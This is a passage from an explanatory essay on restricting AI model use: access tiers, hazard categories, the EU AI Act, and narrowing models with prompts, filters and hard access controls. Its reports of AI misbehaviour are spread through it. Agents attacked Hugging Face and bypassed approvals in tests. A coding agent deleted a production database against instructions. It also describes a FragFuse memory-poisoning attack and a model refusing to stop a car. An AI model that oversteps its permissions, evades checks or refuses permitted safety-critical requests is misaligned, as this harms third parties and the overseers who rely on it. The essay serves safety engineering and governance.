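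OpenAI began more cautiously with GPT-6 Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would initially get its most advanced cyber capabilities, with wider access to follow through Daybreak. On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised security research, to selected Daybreak Red customers. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI rates both models "Critical" for cybersecurity. By default, customers' software can reach GPT-6 Cyber only from approved networks.

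The developers also watch approved users more closely. Anthropic normally keeps prompts and responses from Mythos models for 30 days, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and its staff can review what the automated monitors flag. For large customers that refuse to let a supplier keep their data, Anthropic is building a system in which the customer stores the records and, by default, does any human review itself. This protects the customer's trade secrets but leaves the customer to investigate its own staff.

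### Biologists and teenagers

Anthropic applies the same method to biology, where a skill that helps to design gene therapies could also help to design a dangerous virus. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* states that Fable models block professional biology and drug development queries, so most researchers have to use Opus instead. Approved life scientists can use Mythos through a separate programme, developed with the US government. Each approval covers one field, so a security firm admitted to the cyber programme is still subject to the ordinary biology safeguards.

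Age checks limit access to protect the user rather than other people. In early 2026 OpenAI began to estimate the ages of ChatGPT users from signals such as their stated age, how old the account is and what time of day they are active. It gives users it judges to be under 18 a more restricted version, and adults it has misjudged can prove their age with a selfie or an ID. Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, went further in November 2025 and barred under-18s from open-ended chats.

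Age estimates are bound to be wrong fairly often. If they misjudged one adult in 100, a service with a billion adult users would treat ten million of them as children. Asking everyone for ID would be more accurate, but the IDs could leak. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed a breach at a contractor that reviewed age appeals, which may have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users.

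### Trusting the user instead of listing the uses

Nobody can list all legitimate security work in advance, and the text of a request often doesn't show whether the work is legitimate. The argument for access tiers is that the developer can instead find out who is asking. An approved professional knows the system they are testing, has its owner's permission and is accountable for the result, so the developer can let that person choose the task.

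OpenAI has made a version of this argument. According to CyberScoop, the company said it isn't practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Strictly speaking, though, OpenAI does decide, because it reviews the applications.

Both developers also limit what trusted users may do with their models. Anthropic describes the work that each tier is for, and bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and several other activities in every tier. A firm that wants to use its access to serve customers needs separate approval for each service or product. Anthropic will approve a service in which the firm's own staff run the model and the customer receives only finished work, but it doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* likewise says that access stays with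 the approved partner and that each engagement has agreed boundaries. Both companies' rules resemble those for pesticides, which combine a certificate for the person with a label for the product.

Even this weaker argument assumes, among other things, that approved people rarely make serious mistakes. A tester with good certificates may still attack a stranger's computers by mistyping one digit of a network address. Anthropic requires in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand, which would catch a misunderstanding but not the typing error. OpenAI's checks on whether GPT-6 Cyber's behaviour matches the user's authorisation might catch it, if the authorisation lists the addresses.

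### Borrowed credentials

The developer also has to assume that the people using the model are the ones it approved. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. They had been using it regularly for about two weeks when the story appeared. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that they used the credentials of a forum member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the activity went beyond the contractor's systems.

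The group reportedly did not use the model for cybersecurity, and no harm has been reported. But the restriction failed on the first day, even though this was one of the most restricted AI models in the world.

Both companies have since tightened the rules for accounts. OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys since September. Anthropic requires frequent replacement of the keys that software uses to log in, and plans to stop allowing such keys in Defense Access from 15 December. These measures work well against stolen passwords but are much less effective if an approved person shares access with friends, as seems to have happened here.

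The risk that an approved account ends up in the wrong hands grows with the number of accounts. Suppose the chance is one in 1,000 per account per year, a figure invented for illustration. With 100 accounts, the chance of at least one case in a year is about 10%. With 1,000 accounts, it is 63%. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. At the same rate, 200,000 accounts would mean about 200 cases a year. Monitoring therefore matters more as a programme expands, because the developer has to assume that some approved accounts are in the wrong hands.

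### A trusted user with an untrustworthy agent

Vetting a person also does not vet the agent that works for them. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI itself was running them in a test, so an identity check on the user would not have prevented the attack.

OpenAI has also made a large improvement by training the model, rather than by choosing its users more carefully. In tests without the safety instructions that OpenAI adds in real use, GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. These are OpenAI's own figures, and the rate in customers' networks could be quite different.

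Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was much less likely than Mythos 5 to try to access resources outside its test environment when given an impossible task, but it could still sometimes bypass approvals. Access tiers can increase this risk because the people with the most access also have the fewest safeguards between the agent and the outside world. OpenAI acknowledges that reducing safeguards adds risk from misalignment as well as misuse. It advises customers to run agents in isolated environments and specify which systems the agents may access, which in effect asks customers to define an operational design domain.

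### The people outside

Tiers are harder to defend because they burden some users much more than others. Most Fable users may lose little, since Opus is a capable substitute and more than 95% of sessions never needed it. But a drug researcher would have run into the biology safeguards all day, while a novelist might never notice them.

Defenders have complained too. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many were getting high refusal rates from the leading models. The Vanguard USA reports that some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can download a model and strip out its safeguards. The objection is serious because access tiers restrict only people who go through the developer. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos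 within 6 to 12 months, possibly released without safeguards. If so, restricting access mainly gives defenders more time, and a slow approval process wastes some of it.

Small organisations are also likely to find it harder to collect evidence and meet the security requirements. Cost may be another obstacle. OpenAI is offering $1 billion of subsidised Daybreak access over six months to groups such as local governments, community banks and nonprofits.

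Access can also depend on nationality, whatever the applicant's record. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September, only a set of American organisations could use it. In June, Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after launching them because of a US export control directive. DIGIT reported that the government later lifted the controls, which had restricted foreign access. A hospital abroad that relied on one of the suspended models for its defences would have needed a backup.

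### What a licence does and doesn't supply

Of the five functions of a domain, access tiers are best suited to checking that the system is inside it. Software can verify an account, a security key and a network address before the system answers, much as a car checks its sensors and the driver's seat belt. But these checks show only that the request comes from an approved account. To judge whether the requested work is allowed, the system needs a written scope to compare it with.

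Tiers also make clear what happens when a request or an organisation goes past a limit. Sending a request to a weaker model is gentler than refusing it, and the weaker model may give a worried beginner all the help they need. Other limits are more abrupt. If an organisation adds a 76th user to Red Team Access, all its workspaces lose the cyber programme until the number of users comes down.

When access is limited to a tier, engineers doing hazard analysis and testing know who the users are and roughly what work they do. They can test how an agent behaves during an authorised break-in and whether the public version refuses to help with one. They still have to analyse stolen accounts, careless users and disobedient agents. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* points out that OpenAI's safety framework governs how capable a model is, not who may use it. A safety case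 for a tier would need to cover both capability and access.

Limiting who may use a model suits abilities that few people need. Most people never need to write attack code, so a developer can reasonably ask for credentials from those who do. But almost everyone has health questions, and a developer could not require a medical licence from everyone who wants a blood test explained.

Access tiers divide responsibility more clearly than an ordinary acceptable-use policy, because users have proved who they are and agreed to a scope of use. For some services, Anthropic also requires a named company officer to sign off. However, the developer itself decides who gets access, whereas a pilot's licence comes from a public body, usually with a right of appeal. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and an applicant it turns down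 can apply again after seven days. The US government helps review applications only for Specialized Access.

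## Dividing uses into classes of context

Almost everyone has health questions, so a developer can't reserve them for people with a licence. It could instead treat health as one class of use, work out what a model must do to be acceptably safe there, and then do the same for education, law, recruitment and so on. No single description would have to cover everything people do with the model, and the list of classes would be finite. Khlaaf proposed such a scheme in 2023 for people who assess AI systems. The EU AI Act has a legal version, which covers only the uses lawmakers thought most likely to do serious harm.

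### Five categories

Khlaaf thinks that nobody can assess a general-purpose model without an operational design domain (ODD). She replaced the roads and weather in a car's ODD with five categories, and an assessor fills in all five for each hazard. The last column counts the entries at the most detailed level of her lists.

| Category | What the assessor records | Some of the entries | Number of entries |
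|---|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field of use | Human health, law, arts and culture | 17 |
| Users and agents | The people involved | End user, data subject, data labeller | 16 |
| Vector | The part of the system through which harm arises | Training data, source code, user interface | 17 |
| Protected characteristics | The group that may suffer most | Race, age, disability | 19 |
| Assets | What an organisation could lose | Data, computing power, money, staff | 7 |

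"Users and agents" covers more people than the name suggests, including those whose data went into the model. Nine of its entries are jobs for a "human in the loop", such as correcting the system, slowing it down or taking responsibility for its decisions. Khlaaf complains that companies put a person in the loop without saying what that person is for, and then treat the system as safe.

Protected characteristics have their own category because most of the harms researchers had identified fell disproportionately on protected groups. The five categories are a baseline, and she encourages organisations to add their own.

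### The skin-cancer classifier

One of her sample entries concerns software that checks pictures of skin for cancer. The assessor first records the source of the hazard, which is how the developer trained the model. The hazard is that the training images don't properly represent some groups of people. It does harm when somebody uses the classifier on skin that isn't white.

The five categories are the application (human health), the person involved (the end user), the vector (training data), the protected characteristic (race), and the asset (data). The possible effect is that the classifier misses a cancer or labels it benign.

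Khlaaf rates this hazard 2B, which means "critical" and "probable". Her definition of critical includes a serious error affecting many people, while the category above it, catastrophic, includes death. A missed melanoma can kill, so another assessor might reasonably have chosen 1B. She leaves blank the columns for remedies and for the rating after they are applied. A developer might collect more pictures of darker skin, test again and enter a lower rating.

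The column for race is useful because an overall score can hide poor performance on one group. Suppose, with invented figures, that the classifier finds 95% of cancers on light skin and 70% on dark skin, and that 90% of the cancers in the test are on light skin. The overall score is 92.5%, which looks good. An assessor who has to consider race would ask for the two scores separately.

The entry leaves out whether the end user is a dermatologist or a person at home with a phone, which is equally important. A dermatologist who distrusts the result can send a tissue sample to a laboratory.

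### Counting the combinations

Khlaaf asks assessors to go through every category and subcategory, even those that don't look risky, and to consider the hazards that arise when they interact. Her lists allow 17 × 16 × 17 × 19 × 7 = 614,992 combinations. An assessor who spent ten minutes on each would need about 60 years.

Fixing the application removes the factor of 17 and leaves 36,176 combinations, or about three and a half years of work at the same pace. Nobody would assess them all, since many make little sense and a good assessor would dismiss whole blocks at once. But her form allows only one protected characteristic per hazard, and a hazard may be worst for people with two, such as older women. Allowing pairs as well as single characteristics would raise the number of entries from 19 to 190 and multiply the work by ten.

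She wants a separate assessment for each intended use partly because of the count, but mainly because, she argues, the same risk can have different sources and consequences in different applications. Bias in a birthday greeting, for example, does far less damage than the same bias in a ranking of job applicants.

A developer of a general-purpose model would therefore need at least 17 assessments, and in practice many more, because each application covers very different products. Human health, for example, includes both the skin-cancer classifier and an assistant that reminds people to drink water.

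### The European Union's list

The AI Act can use a much shorter list because it leaves most uses alone. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two ways for a system to count as high-risk. One applies to products regulated by the laws listed in Annex I of the Act. AI that is such a product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product needs a safety assessment by an outside body.

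The other is through Annex III, which covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Only particular uses within these areas are high-risk. There are 25 of them if all of critical infrastructure counts as one.

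Lawmakers defined these uses by what the system does to people, so they are narrower than Khlaaf's applications. Her "productivity and education" category would include both a tutor and software that marks exams. Under the European Commission's reading of the Act, software that marks work counting towards a final grade is high-risk, but a tutor that only gives a student feedback is not.

A provider can also claim an exemption for a system that has only a minor part in a decision, such as doing a narrow procedural task, polishing work that a person has finished, looking for patterns in past decisions, or preparing material for a later assessment. Software that sorts school applications by year group could qualify, but software that marks some applications as more useful than others probably could not. A system that profiles people never qualifies. Having a human approve each result doesn't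 by itself take a system out of the high-risk class.

High-risk systems have to meet requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping and human oversight, according to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I systems, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026, one reason was that the technical standards were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

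Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* adds that systems in service before the new dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A chatbot that gets a new model every few months might well meet that condition.

### Whether a provider can opt out

A general-purpose chatbot can be put to most of the 25 uses. If somebody pastes in the documents, it can rank job applicants, mark exams or draft a judge's reasoning. Its provider might hope to keep it out of the high-risk class by forbidding such uses in its terms of service.

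Under the European Commission's draft, if a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses become part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. A ban in the terms of use is "insufficient" if the provider's advertising or examples promote the banned use. Any limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent in everything the provider publishes.

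DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk. The law firm thinks it may be a demanding standard, since many providers advertise their assistants for recruitment, legal research and public administration.

The provider's wording also affects who carries the legal duties. One example is the employee who screens CVs with Copilot although Microsoft forbids it. If Microsoft had excluded recruitment clearly and everywhere, the employer would be changing the system's purpose and could take on the provider's duties. If Microsoft's marketing had promoted recruitment anyway, the purpose would already include it, so the employer would not be changing it. An employer would therefore have to check its supplier's marketing to find out whether it had become a provider. The Commission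 is preparing separate guidelines on this part of the Act.

When a provider properly excludes recruitment, recruitment becomes foreseeable misuse, which only providers of high-risk systems have to assess. A provider that succeeds in excluding every high-risk use therefore does not have to examine what happens when customers ignore the exclusion, although the Act places other duties on providers of the most capable models.

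All of this could change because the guidelines are not binding, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the Commission doesn't appear to have adopted a final version of the guidelines since its consultation closed on 23 July 2026.

### From homework to medication to self-harm

Classes are easier to apply to a product that does one thing than to a general chatbot. For example, a 17-year-old might open a chatbot for help with an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*. After half an hour she mentions that she can't sleep, and asks whether she can take a second dose of her tablets. A few messages later she writes that she has been thinking about hurting herself.

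| What she asks | Khlaaf's application | The EU's high-risk list, in the Commission's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Help with the essay | Productivity and education | Not high-risk, because she chose to use the chatbot and it awards no qualification |
| Whether to take a second dose | Human health | Not in Annex III |
| What to do about thoughts of self-harm | Human health | High-risk if the system is meant for triage in emergency mental health services |

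The only high-risk entry probably doesn't apply to her, because the provider never meant the chatbot to sort emergency contacts by urgency. Even if the provider said so in every advertisement, she would still type the message. Her needs changed within an hour, but a provider classifies its system once, before sale.

Separate assessments of education and health could also miss the danger in this conversation. A tester checking health answers might accept "the leaflet allows a second dose" as correct, and it would be for most people who ask. It is a bad answer for this user, but the reason comes up only after the model has answered. With 17 applications, a conversation can change application twice in 17 × 16 × 16 = 4,352 ways, and separate assessments cover none of these changes.

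A developer could pick out the few of the 4,352 changes that lead to dangerous contexts and test those thoroughly, without studying the rest. It could also have the system apply the more cautious class whenever a message fits two, and keep that class for the rest of the conversation. This would help the student, but it would make the system too cautious with some other people. The essay is about a play in which two teenagers kill themselves, so a crude classifier would treat every student assigned it as being in crisis.

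### Software for a hospital

The problem is different for a coding assistant because the danger arises after the conversation ends. Suppose a programmer at a hospital asks it for three things in one afternoon.

The first is a page for booking appointments, which is low-risk. The European Commission gives appointment scheduling as an example of a use outside its emergency class.

The programmer then asks for a function that multiplies a weight by a rate and rounds the result to one decimal place. The rounding is harmless in a program that calculates postage. In one that calculates a drug dose for a 3.4 kg baby at 0.01 mg per kilogram, the correct dose is 0.034 mg, but the function returns zero. The request may not mention babies, drugs or a hospital, in which case neither the assistant nor its developer can tell which class it belongs to. If it does, it fits at least two of Khlaaf's applications,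 human health and safety-critical infrastructure, and arguably a third, science and technology.

Annex III has no entry for programming, and the finished function contains no AI. The safeguard therefore has to come from the rules on medical software, which require the company that supplies the dosing program to show that it works, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. It makes sense to place the duty there, but the safeguard depends on someone checking code that is now written much faster than before.

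Finally, the programmer asks for a tool that sends each new arrival's symptoms to a language model and sorts the emergency department's queue. Now the model itself runs in the hospital, and prioritising emergency patients is on the high-risk list. The programmer couldn't avoid the high-risk classification by having one model summarise the symptoms and another sort the summaries, because the European Commission would treat linked parts that jointly influence a decision as a single system.

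ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that, under Annex I, AI can count as a safety component whatever its provider intended, if it is part of a product and its failure could endanger people. A model built into an infusion pump might therefore qualify even if its developer described it only as a writing assistant. A coding assistant that helped write the pump's software but isn't part of the pump probably would not.

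### Overlapping, invisible and broad classes

Khlaaf acknowledges that her lists overlap. Data, for example, is both a vector and an asset, and "birth" appears twice among the protected characteristics. This does little harm in a checklist, because overlap may lead an assessor to find the same hazard twice but not to miss it.

An overlap between classes could leave a provider unsure which legal rules to follow. The AI Act largely avoids this by attaching the same requirements to every use in Annex III, so a provider has the same duties whether its system falls into one class or two. But this also makes the requirements very general. The provider of a CV ranker and the provider of an ambulance dispatch system both have to manage risk and arrange human oversight, and each has to work out what that means for its own system.

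The input often doesn't show which class of context a model is being used in. The European Commission counts a learning assistant as high-risk if teachers use its reports to decide grades. The same feedback would not be high-risk if only the student read it, and nothing in the student's essay shows which will happen. When a school buys a product for a stated purpose, the model doesn't need this information because the school has it. The developer of a general chatbot could ask users to choose a class, but the student would choose homework even if a teacher later used the feedback for grading, and somebody who wanted fewer safeguards would choose fiction.

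The classes also specify few of the conditions inside them. A car's ODD might specify the speed and the rain, but a class such as "human health" doesn't identify the patient or the illness. Khlaaf replies that organisations can refine the categories, though each refinement multiplies the combinations. The AI Act leaves this to providers, who have to describe the conditions of use for their own systems. Annex III therefore serves more as a list of uses for which somebody has to write a domain than as a replacement for one.

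It is better at dividing responsibility, since each high-risk system has a provider and usually a deployer with their own duties, some of which pass down the supply chain. But people disagree about who fills which role. Mondaq reports that sixteen arbitral institutions, which administer private hearings of legal disputes, warned the Commission in July that its draft risked putting duties on the wrong actors. An institution may supply the AI tool while the arbitrators decide the case, and the institutions think the draft obscures who should be responsible for the result.

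Neither scheme specifies what a system should do when a conversation moves from one class to another. The EU's list is also closed, so a use not on it carries no high-risk duties until the Commission, which must review the list every year, formally adds it. Using photographs to find out which wild mushrooms are safe to eat falls under none of the list's eight areas, but an assessor using Khlaaf's categories could classify this use under human health and consider what happens if the model is wrong.

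## Narrowing a general model to one product

A company that builds a product on a general-purpose model can avoid sorting every possible use into classes by picking one use and trying to confine the model to it. The online shop from the refund example doesn't need to decide whether photographs of wild mushrooms belong under human health, because its assistant shouldn't answer questions about mushrooms.

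Narrowing gives the shop something like an operational design domain (ODD), since it can write down the task, the users and the limits, and test against them. But the model behind its assistant can still identify mushrooms and explain blood tests, and the shop has to stop it from doing so.

### Six ways to narrow a model

| Means | What it constrains | In the refund assistant | What keeps the limit in place |
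|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The model's instructions | "Deal only with refunds" | The model's compliance |
| Fine-tuning | The model's habits | Extra training on past refund conversations | The model's compliance |
| Topic filter | Messages going in or out | A second model blocks anything unrelated to an order | A classifier, which makes mistakes |
| Retrieval limits | The documents the model receives | Only the refund policy and the customer's own orders | Software, but the model can still add to them |
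| Tool permissions | The actions the model can take | The payment program rejects amounts over £100 | Software |
| Interface | What users can submit | Customers pick an order from a list | Software |

A system prompt is text that the company puts before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. It can take as little as an afternoon to write, and Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, suspects that so many applications rely on system prompts because they are easy to write.

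Fine-tuning trains a model further on examples of the task, and it sometimes changes the model in unintended ways. Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026) warn in *Granite. Trust Policy Tools* that it can weaken the developer's safety training, so a company that fine-tunes a model needs extra protection.

Ready-made topic filters follow their makers' general principles, which rarely cover a particular company's concerns, such as what the assistant may say about competitors. Baracaldo and colleagues propose a file format that both lawyers and engineers can read. For each risk, the company states what an answer may and may not contain, how the model should decline, and which error code to record when an answer breaks the rule.

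With retrieval, software searches a set of documents and passes the relevant passages to the model. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) expect that a model working from supplied text will have little opportunity to insert unsuitable material from its training, although it may still misread the text.

### Asking the model and enforcing the rule

Baracaldo of IBM Research distinguishes soft enforcement, which depends on a model's probabilistic behaviour, from hard enforcement, in which ordinary software applies a fixed rule. Soft enforcement includes alignment, the training that shapes how a model behaves, while hard enforcement includes access control, which determines whether a user or program may open a file or call a tool. She uses the term "Pretty Please" enforcement for cases where a company writes a rule into a prompt and relies on the model to follow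 it.

If the £100 refund limit exists only in the system prompt, the customer's pasted email may cause the model to ignore it. Putting the limit in the payment program blocks any larger refund, even if the email completely misleads the model.

Baracaldo gives the real example of a coding agent that deleted a production database after being clearly told not to change anything. She blames the company's reliance on an instruction where access control would have worked.

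Hard enforcement needs a rule that a program can evaluate, such as one based on an amount, a date or the owner of an order. No program can reliably decide whether an answer flatters the user, so Baracaldo accepts soft enforcement as the best available way to prevent flattery. She objects to soft enforcement of rules that software could apply.

In conventional security software, one component intercepts each request and another grants or denies it by looking up the rules. The same rules apply whatever the model's reason for making the request. Companies lose this advantage if they let a second language model make the decision. Baracaldo describes an attack called FragFuse, which mixed pieces of a forbidden instruction with harmless content in an agent's long-term memory. It got past every model-based check its inventors tested.

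### How well models stay on task

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, measured what system prompts can achieve on their own. They wrote 21 prompts that each turned a model into an assistant for one job, such as helping bank customers or scheduling medical appointments. The prompts covered the assistant's role, what it should do and must refuse, how to resist attempts to override its instructions, and what to reply to requests outside its job.

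Each assistant received 50 questions that belonged to its job and up to 3,351 that didn't, all from a collection of factual multiple-choice exam questions. It also received disguised versions of the off-topic questions, which another language model had rewritten to look like requests from the assistant's field while keeping the actual question. For instance, a question about the boiling point of ethanol might appear in a bank customer's story about a loan for a distillery.

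The score in the last column is the harmonic mean of the share of proper questions a model answered and its average refusal rate on the two off-topic sets. A model therefore can't score well by only answering proper questions or only refusing off-topic ones. The figures are for English.

| Model | Proper questions answered | Off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused | Score |
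|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 95% | 95% | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 100% | 99% | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 98% | 63% | 89 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73% | 100% | 76% | 80 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99% | 99% | 29% | 78 |
| GPT-4o mini | 65% | 98% | 93% | 77 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 8% | 78% | 60 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 100% | 70% | 4% | 54 |

The best models of 2025 did well, and their successors may do better, but a shop might well choose a cheaper model, and the cheaper ones did much worse. A product can also score well and still annoy its users. Mistral scored 80 despite refusing more than a quarter of legitimate questions.

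Lei and colleagues added one sentence after each question, telling the model to forget the text above and focus on its system prompt. With that sentence, Llama-3.3 refused 85% of the disguised questions, up from 4%, and still answered 98% of the proper ones. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 43% of the proper questions, up from 3%. A company therefore has to test its prompt on the model it uses, and test again if it changes either.

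Lei and colleagues treat any off-topic answer as a sign that the company has lost control of its assistant, which is rather too strong. A bank's assistant does no harm by giving the boiling point of ethanol, and a model might be loose about trivia but strict about important rules. Their off-topic questions also came from well outside each assistant's field, whereas the dangerous ones often fall just outside it. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that answers questions about how to configure a clinical research platform. If a user asks it which treatment to choose, the answer could breach professional or regulatory limits even if it is correct.

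### Long conversations

Models keep to their limits less well as a conversation goes on. Lei and colleagues let an assistant for staff questions answer one disguised off-topic question, then tested it again. Llama-3.3's refusal rate fell from almost 100% to 53% for plain off-topic questions and from 69% to 3% for disguised ones.

Models break custom rules of behaviour more often when a user persists. *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025) tested six models on such rules. With single messages, the models broke at most 4% of the rules. When an automated attacker planned whole conversations and had five attempts, with one success counting as a violation, the figure ranged from 25% for GPT-4o to 84% for a small Qwen model.

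*Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) tested seven models that had to keep improving a research proposal within fixed constraints. Their proposals stopped meeting the constraints, even though the models could still restate them almost perfectly when asked.

Models also struggle when the rules change. In *StateWise* (2026), a small Llama model followed 89% of the current rules at the start of a conversation but 65% by the eighth exchange. Asking it to write out the current rules before each answer made it perform worse, and its list was right only 0.3% of the time. *StateWise* proposes having ordinary software keep the list instead. Larger models may do better, but *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) also found that accuracy fell over long conversations, by more than 40% when models had to follow several instructions at once.

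The rules in the last three studies came from users or from the task, so the results may not carry over exactly to a company's system prompt. The scores are also less precise than they look. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026), which tested chatbots that had to follow several company policies at once, found that error rates depended on which model family did the grading.

System prompts can still be useful. In *One Battle After Another* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro followed instructions noticeably less well without one, though Llama 4 did slightly better. A company should write a good system prompt and plan for cases where the model doesn't follow it.

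### Layers of protection

Factory safety officers rank controls by how little they depend on people behaving well. Removing a danger comes first, followed by replacing it with something safer, guarding against it with equipment, giving people instructions, and finally protective clothing. For the agent that deleted a database, removing the danger would mean giving it no way to delete anything. A system prompt counts as an instruction, near the bottom of the ranking, and a backup of the database is comparable to protective clothing.

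Chemical engineers also count layers of protection, such as an alarm, an automatic shutdown and a relief valve. A layer counts only if it still works when the others have failed. Baracaldo thinks many AI companies miscount their layers. Better training makes a model more reliable and prompts may guide it, but together they are still one layer. She also advises against using a model to guard itself.

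Suppose the shop adds a topic filter that catches 95% of plainly off-topic questions and half of the disguised ones (both figures are invented for illustration). In the OffTopicEval results, GPT-5 missed 1.6% of the plainly off-topic questions and 37% of the disguised ones. If the filter and the model fail independently, about one in 1,200 plainly off-topic questions and nearly one in five disguised ones get through both. More disguised questions would get through if the filter and the model tended to miss the same ones, which seems likely if both are language models.

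Habli and colleagues, at the University of York, describe protecting an AI component with a separate monitor that works differently from it. When the component stabilises a drone, the monitor can limit the AI's output so that the propellers never receive an unexpectedly large change of direction. Engineers then need to prove less about the AI, because its worst output can't reach the motors. This works because engineers can define "unexpectedly large" in numbers.

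### Guards with very small domains

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) base their approach on this idea in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They don't believe anyone can show that a learned component is reliable enough for critical work, so they want to trust it as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that engineers fully understand.

Their example of such a guard is automatic emergency braking, which doesn't have to drive the car. It needs a simple sensor, such as radar, and some equations of motion. Engineers can give strong assurance for it within what Bloomfield and Rushby call a micro-ODD, such as "forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph".

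Simple guards are crude. When a self-driving car approaches a cardboard box, its main system may correctly plan to drive over it, but the emergency brake detects only an obstruction and stops the car hard, perhaps causing the car behind to hit it. Bloomfield and Rushby would add an intermediate system that changes lanes earlier as a precaution, so that the emergency brake is needed less often. They would also use several guards for different micro-ODDs and a selector to choose among them. The selector probably needs machine learning to recognise the conditions, which brings back a little of the problem, although its job is much simpler than driving.

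Language models are harder to guard because, without a stated purpose, the guards can enforce only general standards such as ethics and law. Stating a purpose lets engineers give each guard something specific to check. For example, a program can check computer code that a model has written and return any errors so the model can try again. The shop's £100 limit is also a specific check, with a very narrow domain.

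They also call language models "completely unpredictable" because these systems lack a model of the world. That is too strong, and they accept in the same paper that implicit world models may emerge in training. The case for guards doesn't depend on complete unpredictability, since a model that fails only occasionally needs them too.

### A car that takes spoken orders

Talk2Drive is an open-source system that lets a driver control a car by talking to it. Speech recognition software turns the driver's words into text, and a language model interprets the text using a prompt written for the situation and produces a command that operates the car. This use is very narrow compared with a chatbot's, with one user and a short list of manoeuvres.

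In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), Feakins, Habli and colleagues from York and Jaguar Land Rover ran bench tests with four models. They spoke 30 commands into a laptop, ten each for motorways, junctions and parking.

| Model | Average time from speech to command | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s |
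| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (model alone) | 105.1 s |

A car at 100 km/h covers about 50 metres in 1.8 seconds and nearly three kilometres in 105 seconds. In one of UN Regulation 157's models, a careful human driver starts braking after 1.15 seconds.

The content of the commands was also a problem. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with that request. Refusing a request is usually safe for a chatbot, but not for a system that has been asked to stop a car. In another run, the speech software returned nothing when the driver asked to slow down and move to the right-hand lane, and Claude Opus 4.5 moved the car left. Once the software transcribed an English sentence as Welsh, and the system issued a command anyway.

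Feakins and colleagues set these results in a safety argument whose top claim is that the feature is acceptably safe as part of a particular vehicle in a defined domain. Below that claim, they consider one hazardous event, delayed steering, and two of its causes. For delay caused by a slow model, they look for evidence on computing hardware, choice of model and continued testing. For delay caused by a mismatch between the model's behaviour and the driver's intent, they look at choice of model, evaluation and safeguards. They leave both branches incomplete because the models were too slow or made mistakes, and because it is unclear how a safety monitor would work.

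Feakins and colleagues tested thirty commands on a laptop, which is enough to show only that such failures can happen, and they claim no more. They compared the models with keyword rules but don't treat the rules' outputs as correct answers. The rules turned "Please speed up" into a lane change, but they matched "Stop here please" to the stop command, so a designer could let a plain keyword check handle stopping without the model.

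### A scribe in the consulting room

An ambient scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note. Much of the narrowing comes from the interface. The doctor has no text box for other requests, the input is one conversation, and the output is a note in a fixed layout that the doctor checks before it enters the record.

Under NHS England's guidance of April 2025, a product that only transcribes speech is unlikely to be a medical device, but one that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation is likely to be one. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates medical devices. NHS standards also require a clinical safety case from the supplier and another from the organisation that uses the product, so a hospital can't rely on the supplier's alone.

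The consultancy Emergo by UL similarly advises device makers that build on a general-purpose model to carry out their own evaluations for the intended use, involve clinicians and patient representatives, and test how well the product withstands manipulation.

The BIG argument (balanced, integrated and grounded), from Habli and colleagues, shows how the parts could fit together. It has four modules, which for a scribe might look like this:

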